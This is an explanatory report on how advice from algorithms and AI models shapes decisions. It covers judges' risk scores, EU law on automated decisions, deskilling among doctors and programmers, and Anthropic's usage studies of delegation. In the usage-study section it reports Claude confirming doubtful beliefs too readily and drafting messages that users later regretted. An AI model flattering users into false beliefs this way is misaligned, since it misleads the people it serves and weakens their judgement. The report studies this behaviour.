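Judges made the final decision in all these places, but the scores still changed what happened to some defendants in Virginia, Wisconsin and Utah. This is strong evidence against the claim that advice does not influence its user, and stronger than a laboratory result because real people's freedom was at stake. But judges were also lenient with young defendants, overrode most recommendations of release in Utah, and paid little attention to the tool in Pennsylvania. Predictions of harm or benefit that assumed people obey software would have been wrong in all these places.

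Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. The first conclusion fits the evidence, though their review came out in March 2026, three months before the Utah results. A change from 18% to 24% is small as a share of all cases, but it means nearly a third more people released without bail. The second is less secure. Judges often disagree with the recommendations, but they could still be following the mistaken ones, which would be automation bias.

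The trials also support the view that the risk is ordinary. A court can measure how a score affects its decisions by giving it to judges only in even-numbered cases, which takes patience and record-keeping but no scientific breakthrough. However, the trials tested only simple checklists, and a language model that wrote a persuasive argument for detention would be a different kind of adviser.

### Loomis and Malenchik

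Two American state supreme courts have allowed risk scores at sentencing because the judge keeps the final say. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana court trusted trial judges to give scores appropriate weight. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected to a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula he could not inspect. The Wisconsin court let judges use such scores as long as they exercised discretion, and it required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany each one. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court said it would have imposed the same sentence without the score. (Computer records that serve as evidence of a crime, as in Britain's Horizon prosecutions, raise a different legal question.)

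Both rulings put the responsibility on the judge, which matches the third claim in the phrase "neutral tool". Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the Wisconsin court's reasoning is self-defeating. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it may only support sentences that judges would have imposed anyway.

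A defender of the ruling could compare the score to a character reference, which usually confirms what the judge already thinks and occasionally changes the outcome of a close case. Nobody says that the person who wrote the reference sentenced the defendant. A score can coherently play this role, but a defender who makes this comparison concedes that the score will decide some cases.

The Virginia results make that concession more serious, because they suggest that a judge may not be able to tell which cases those are. Every judge sentencing a defendant near the cutoff could have sincerely said that the tick was only one factor among many, yet across all these cases it was decisive for about six defendants in a hundred. So a judge's assurance that she would have done the same anyway is weak evidence about a single case. Researchers can measure the tick's influence across thousands of cases,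 but they can't tell a particular defendant whether it decided his.

### When European law treats a score as a decision

European data protection law makes a similar distinction between machines that decide and machines that advise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green points out that an organisation can try to escape this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

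In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her only general information, saying its method was a trade secret and its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low almost always led to refusal.

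The ruling rejects the idea that responsibility always lies with whoever acts last. It also makes the legal status of a score depend on how other people use it. A credit score that lenders almost always follow can count as a decision, while an equally accurate score that they often override may remain advice. By that standard, Utah's recommendations of release look like advice. (European criminal justice has its own rules on automated decisions, in a separate directive.)

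The test is hard to apply in practice, as the Wisconsin figures show. A lender might agree with a score 95% of the time because it follows the score, or because it would have refused the same people anyway. Telling these apart requires knowing what the lender would decide without the score, and few lenders have reason to find out.

Influence also matters under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as credit, policing and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas from those requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Software that only sorts incoming documents might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate traits such as reliability or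 likely behaviour. A company that sells an AI system for predicting reoffending therefore could not avoid the requirements by showing that judges ignore it. A simple points checklist might not be covered by the Act at all, because the Act is not meant to apply to software that only follows rules written by people.

The person's role matters even more under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The law could therefore forbid one system and allow another that makes similar calculations, because of what a person had already established.

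Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides information or recommendations. Legislators thus recognised that advice carries a risk of its own. But people can know about a bias and still be misled by it, as the physicians in Pakistan were by planted errors, despite their training.

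The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk requirements in areas such as credit and the courts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Whether Article 14 already binds anyone in late 2026 depends on whether the postponement was adopted. The GDPR, as interpreted in SCHUFA, applies in the meantime.

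### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Green thinks laws like these rely on the wrong safeguard. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and the most demanding require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that people are bad at all these forms of oversight, since they often accept wrong advice and reject good advice. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

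His more original argument is that the rules do harm even when everyone obeys them. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a flawed tool can say that a person checks every result, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that person. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies that supplied it had far more power over that error rate than the detective did.

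The strongest reply to the first argument comes from cases where oversight worked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges' decisions were better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating details of the alleged crime. Less successful judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

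Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score much like the maltreatment score discussed throughout this report to help decide which allegations to investigate. Pruss cites research in which the staff narrowed the gap that the score alone would have created between Black and white children. Green himself acknowledges an evaluation in which they overrode many of the score's errors. So people can oversee an algorithm, at least when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks and the authority to act on it. The same oversight rule could also cover a caseworker who has neither, because she sees only the score and has two minutes per allegation.

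This reply leaves the second argument largely intact, because the law can require a person to decide even if that person can't catch the tool's mistakes. *Loomis* is good evidence that institutions use discretion as a justification, since the court relied on it while admitting doubts about the score. It is harder to show that this justification silences criticism. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool was only ever advisory, but the public still objected so strongly that the commission reduced its output to two words, though it did adopt the tool.

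Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing, show evidence that its staff make better decisions with it, and win public approval before using it. He does not want governments to remove the human and let the software decide. His proposals are much stricter than current practice, but they are ordinary controls, so his criticism of human oversight doesn't imply that the risk is extraordinary. Based on the early results from Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment would probably have failed his requirement for evidence there, because the judge made as many mistakes with it as without it.

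## Skill and dependence after prolonged use

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County were able to override many of their score's errors because they knew how to read a case. If caseworkers lose that ability through years of working with a score, they still have the authority to overrule it but no longer know when they should. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is badly wrong in 50 of every 1,000 reports. A caseworker who reads files well notices 30 of these errors, so 20 get through. If she falls out of practice and notices only 10, 40 get through, although the software and the rules haven't changed. An auditor who saw her overruling the score less often might conclude that the score had improved.

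Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automated help. Unlike automation bias, which can affect someone on her first day with a system while the advice is on her screen, deskilling takes time and appears when the advice is missing. To measure it, researchers have to wait and then switch the system off, which few have done. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds something.

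### Polish doctors on days without AI

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed growth-marking software like that in the colonoscopy trials described earlier. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

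Before they began using the AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

It would be surprising if people with decades of practice lost so much in three months, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial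 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that withdrawal time could have had a large effect on detection.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on days without AI but less than before they had the software at all. This would be expected if the new patients simply had fewer adenomas. It also fits the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer, that the doctors had become less attentive and the software made up only part of the loss. They add that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials may have become less attentive too, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

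Detection fell most at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, in one case from 39.7% to 27.6%. Unusually high rates are often partly luck and tend to fall at the next measurement, whatever happens in between. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

### Norwegian doctors after AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Together the doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor doing one series before having AI, another with it, and a third after the researchers had taken it away. A colonoscopy counted as a success if the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

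Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. Their success rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. Their final average gives more weight to doctors who were finding more polyps from the start, because three who had started with below-average rates performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. This could explain why the group seems to have kept more than half of its gain. An analysis that allows for differences between doctors gives an odds ratio of 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34, so there is no sign that they either kept the gain or lost skill.

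| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| AI at the time of the later test | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The two studies' conclusions differ, but their estimates are not far apart. Both intervals include an odds ratio of 0.8, which at the Polish clinics would have meant a fall from 28.4% to about 24%. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the estimates about 7% of the time. The Norwegian trial did not rule out a loss, since its interval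 for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

The studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers, so they don't come from rival groups. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that wants to stop using AI, but most hospitals that buy it intend to keep it, and their doctors will be in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

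The choice of outcome could also explain part of the difference. If the adenomas the Polish doctors missed were mostly tiny, a trial that excluded growths under 5 millimetres would not have detected the loss. This would be the least worrying explanation for patients, because very small growths rarely become cancers. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied too little on the software to lose skill because of it. It didn't help them even while it was on, and some found its alert sound disturbing.

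Three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues are more encouraging. According to a summary by Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software.

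None of these studies measured how well doctors notice growths that the software misses while it is running, which is the ability that matters most for oversight. An experiment cited in several of these papers gives some reason to worry about it. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, and they may have been waiting for the software to mark something instead of searching the bowel wall themselves.

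van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation. They call it "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. The Polish data can't show whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and his co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating", and Sánchez likewise treats it as an early signal that needs confirmation.

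### Doctors who train with AI

A beginner who trains with AI might fail to acquire a skill, rather than lose one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found the opposite. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then performed unaided. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile growths, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

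The proposed explanation is that frequent alerts taught the trainees to look carefully. The doctors trained with AI did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, though this figure was missing for 38% of patients. The result is much less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients suggests. The trainees were not randomly assigned to a method, and with three doctors in each group, one talented trainee could account for the difference. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. The less experienced doctors in Norway, who also used AI early in their careers, showed no clear lasting benefit.

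### Students and programmers

Experiments on learning are larger and better controlled, but they cover hours or weeks instead of years. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with their textbooks and notes. A second could ask GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers.

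Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The tutoring design prevented most of the harm, and pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group, despite their much higher practice grades.

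Professional programmers had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding.

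The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find them. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer needs most when reviewing AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers who had the assistant by how they used it:

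| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

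The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. So using AI does not have to prevent learning, and even letting it write the code may be fine if the programmer then makes sure she understands it. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which pupils got hints and which could get answers.

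Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared an adviser with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and others with a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate pages, but did much worse when asked what their own code contained and how it worked. When all the students later had to extend their pages with only the chatbot to help, those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse.

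This is evidence in favour of AI that only advises, at least compared with AI that does the work. However, the chatbot in the experiment was unusually restrictive. It couldn't see the students' code, and it refused to help with anything beyond syntax. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was also an adviser in the sense used here, since it only put answers in a chat window. Yet the four programmers who had it write everything learned little. Skill seems to depend less on whether a person approves each step than on whether she has to work anything out.

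The students who used the agent said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. People may therefore knowingly give up some understanding. Shen and Tamkin also found that many people were unwilling to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. They were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly, so this doesn't show that they couldn't do the work without AI.

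### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

People can also become emotionally dependent on an adviser, which makes its advice harder to ignore or do without. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured emotional dependence with questions on topics including distress at being separated from the chatbot.

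The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot and conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Participants talked about personal matters, impersonal topics such as history and technology, or whatever they liked. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with either voice were slightly less dependent on it than those with text. Those assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own, but also slightly lonelier.

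Although participants were assigned at random, these comparisons are harder to interpret because the assignment also affected how long people talked. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. If a pleasant voice increases dependence by keeping people in conversation longer, an analysis that holds time constant will miss that effect.

The larger differences were linked to how long participants chose to talk to the chatbot. Those who talked to it longest ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link between long use and dependence was stronger for people assigned impersonal topics, the condition most like asking an ordinary assistant for help. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these outcomes. Someone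 who quarrelled with a friend in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more.

Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it also can't show how people would have changed over a month without one. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Average dependence was low, about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The study gives good reason to watch heavy users, but it does not show that chatbots make typical users dependent.

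### Satellite navigation and autopilots

People lost skills to machines long before chatbots, and satellite navigation is a close comparison because it also only gives advice. In 2020 the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot published tests of 50 regular drivers, who had to find their way through virtual environments without help. Drivers who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The heavier users did not report a worse sense of direction than the others, which suggests that a poor sense of direction was not why they used it more. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and the spatial memory of those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most. Thirteen people are too few to be conclusive, and as in the chatbot study, they chose how much to use it.

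If the effect is real, deskilling by AI looks like a familiar loss, since people get worse at what they no longer practise. The loss matters most where catching the tool's mistakes takes the same skill as doing the job. Most drivers seem happy to rely on satellite navigation and let their mental maps fade, and this is usually safe because they can still tell when they have arrived at the wrong street. But to discover that a risk score is wrong, a caseworker has to read the file and judge it herself, a skill she may have neglected while relying on the score. Programmers have the same problem when they review code.

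Flying is a better comparison for such jobs, since pilots have to take over when the automation fails. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation without AI, and separately audit doctors' performance with and without it. But practice can only preserve abilities that people already have, so it would not help a reviewer judge work that no human could have produced.

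Practicing without AI on real patients also puts those patients at risk. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures hold in routine care, doctors working with the software off would miss adenomas in about eight of every 100 patients that they would have found with it on. Simulation avoids that risk, but the hospital still has to pay for the training hours.

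## Usage records and surveys on handing over decisions

Experiments don't show how often people ask a machine to judge for them in ordinary life, or how much they leave to it, because the experimenters choose the advice that people see. AI companies can count cases of delegation, where a user hands over all or part of a judgement or task, because they have records of what users type. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which is reporting on the Claude models it makes and sells.

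### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors at outside institutions. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

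A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude confirms a doubtful belief or states a guess as fact.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
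- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to an ex-husband.

AI models sorted the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild action distortion potential, and leaving many decisions to Claude across different areas of life as severe.

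More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because if a person rated a conversation moderate, a rating of mild or severe would also pass. The first step also lost about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

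The rates differed greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk of asking a chatbot for advice about a marriage.

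A rate per conversation also doesn't give a rate per person. Someone who talks to Claude five times a week has about 260 conversations a year. If severe reality distortion potential were spread evenly, about 18% of these users would encounter it at least once a year. If most cases came from a few people in crisis, the share would be far smaller. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

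### Why potential is not measured harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's relationship with her doctor. The doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, which creates potential for harm, but a good doctor uses that control to help her. Similarly, a tenant who has Claude write all his letters to his landlord may get exactly the letters he wanted.

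The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of this kind for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted a false belief expressed no regret and kept believing it.

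These figures probably understate the harm, since a user who regretted a message the next day would seldom return to the same conversation to say so. But the study has no comparison group. People also send messages they regret after asking a friend or without asking anyone, and we can't tell from the records whether Claude made this more common.

Users were rarely passive. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, they asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented facts outright, which was rare. In experiments, this kind of flattery made people more certain they were right.

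### A rise over time and higher approval ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. Personal topics became more common, which explains part of the rise, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started giving ratings.

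Better models alone could have produced a rise, without anyone's behaviour getting worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, 600 of them to complain about plain errors, and 20 of the other 400 show disempowerment potential. That is 2% of all rated conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 20 are now 3.3% of the total.

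Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with each kind of potential. They also did so more often where they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much less often where they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. The ratings don't show that people like being misled, because someone who asks for a script and gets a good one has reason to be pleased, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

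High ratings matter because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing its highest-scored reply from as many as 32 barely changed the share of such answers. On these prompts, then, ordinary training would have neither fixed the problem nor made it much worse.

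### How often users hand over a whole task

Anthropic also classifies conversations by how people work with Claude. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a complete task and Claude finishes it with little back-and-forth. In collaborative use, the user learns something, gets feedback or works through several versions. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, gives these shares for its chat product:

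| Month | Directive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 52% |

After the August figures, Anthropic reported in its *Economic Index* that users were giving Claude more autonomy. Three months later, more than half of that increase had disappeared. The company suggested that new features, such as persistent memory, had encouraged people to collaborate. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but three measurements are weak evidence of a trend. By February 2026, collaborative use had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

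Part of the fall may reflect people moving to other products. Suppose 40 of 100 chats are directive, and the users behind ten of those move their work to a coding agent. The directive share then falls from 40% to 33% (30 of 90), although everyone delegates as much as before. Coding was in fact moving out of the chat product. But the November return to collaboration occurred across many kinds of work, so this can't explain the whole fall.

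The measure also tracks how much work users hand over better than how much judgement they hand over. A request to translate a document counts as directive, although the user has handed over no important decision. A woman who spends 80 messages asking Claude whether to leave her husband, and then does what it tells her, could count as collaborating. Many of the most worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe were long exchanges like this.

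*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were much less likely to hand over whole tasks and more likely to refine work with Claude. If familiarity alone moved people from taking advice to delegating, the longer-standing users should have delegated more. However, they may always have worked differently, and the comparison leaves out everyone who joined early and then stopped using Claude.

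### How experienced users supervise an agent

A coding agent that needs permission for every action works much like an adviser, since it proposes each step and the user decides. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can waive this requirement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

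Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But some users may interrupt only because they are impatient. By Claude's own classification, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

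Permission requests had become a formality for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. In August 2026 the company made software checks the default on most individual and team plans, instead of asking users to approve each action. Any later rise in actions taken without a user's approval will partly reflect this change.

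According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

### Independent researchers and surveys

Researchers outside the companies have had few good sources. They can read what companies choose to publish, or use public collections of conversations, which contain more casual use. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts so others could repeat the measurement on other companies' products, where they expect the rates to differ.

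In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its records. According to Anthropic (2026), a Stanford laboratory found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of conversations. In nearly three quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Users usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. So a person can hand over important work and still decide what it is for. But the Stanford researchers add that people varied in how well they understood the result.

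The outside groups were free to publish inconvenient findings but were not fully independent. They saw only categories and percentages that Claude had produced, and nobody could check these against the conversations. Anthropic says in an appendix that it had the final say on which data to share. It removed or redacted categories covering about 4% of the conversations in the Stanford study. In its summary, Anthropic says such changes concerned ways of getting around its safeguards.

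Researchers can survey users of any AI product and ask what they do after a chat ends. But how often people use AI doesn't show how much they delegate to it. A scientist who has AI correct her grammar every morning relies on it less for judgement than one who asks it once a year which experiment to run.

Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who handed over the most tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. This is some evidence against the fear that delegation stops people learning. Those who handed over the most were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. However, the sample left out infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women. People who were unhappy with AI had probably stopped using it.

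Self-reports also miss whatever people don't notice. Few writers in the co-writing experiment noticed that their assistant was slanted, so a survey would not have revealed its influence on them. Anthropic itself notes that skills can erode even while someone reports learning more. People may also forget the hours they spent correcting mistakes when they report how much time they saved.

### Does advice turn into delegation?

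People could hand over more decisions to an AI product because they grow to trust it even though it hasn't changed, because its makers redesign it to act rather than only advise, or because it has proved reliable and checking it is no longer worth the time. These explanations would need different responses, and the usage records support some more strongly than others.

Evidence that trust in AI grows with use is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users waived approval more often, but people who had used chat longer handed over fewer whole tasks. A proper test would follow the same people doing the same work with the same model, and neither comparison does this.

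The evidence for redesign is stronger. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic scored how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median conversation in the chat and office products had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A gap remained when both used the same model, so a more capable model can't explain all of it. People who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code, but a company still has to build a product that lets them delegate.

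Gwern's forecast that tools would give way to agents fits this evidence. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from a system's capability. The August change of default was such a decision. If redesign is the main cause, a regulator or an employer can respond with ordinary rules for defaults.

Some of the reliance looks reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stepping in less often because there is less to correct is not automation bias. Users also seem to be selective, since they refused only 3% of Claude's requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

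A high approval rate can reflect either good judgement or carelessness. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 30 of them harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does a careless user who refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all the harmful ones. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which actions were harmful, and ordinary usage records don't contain that information.

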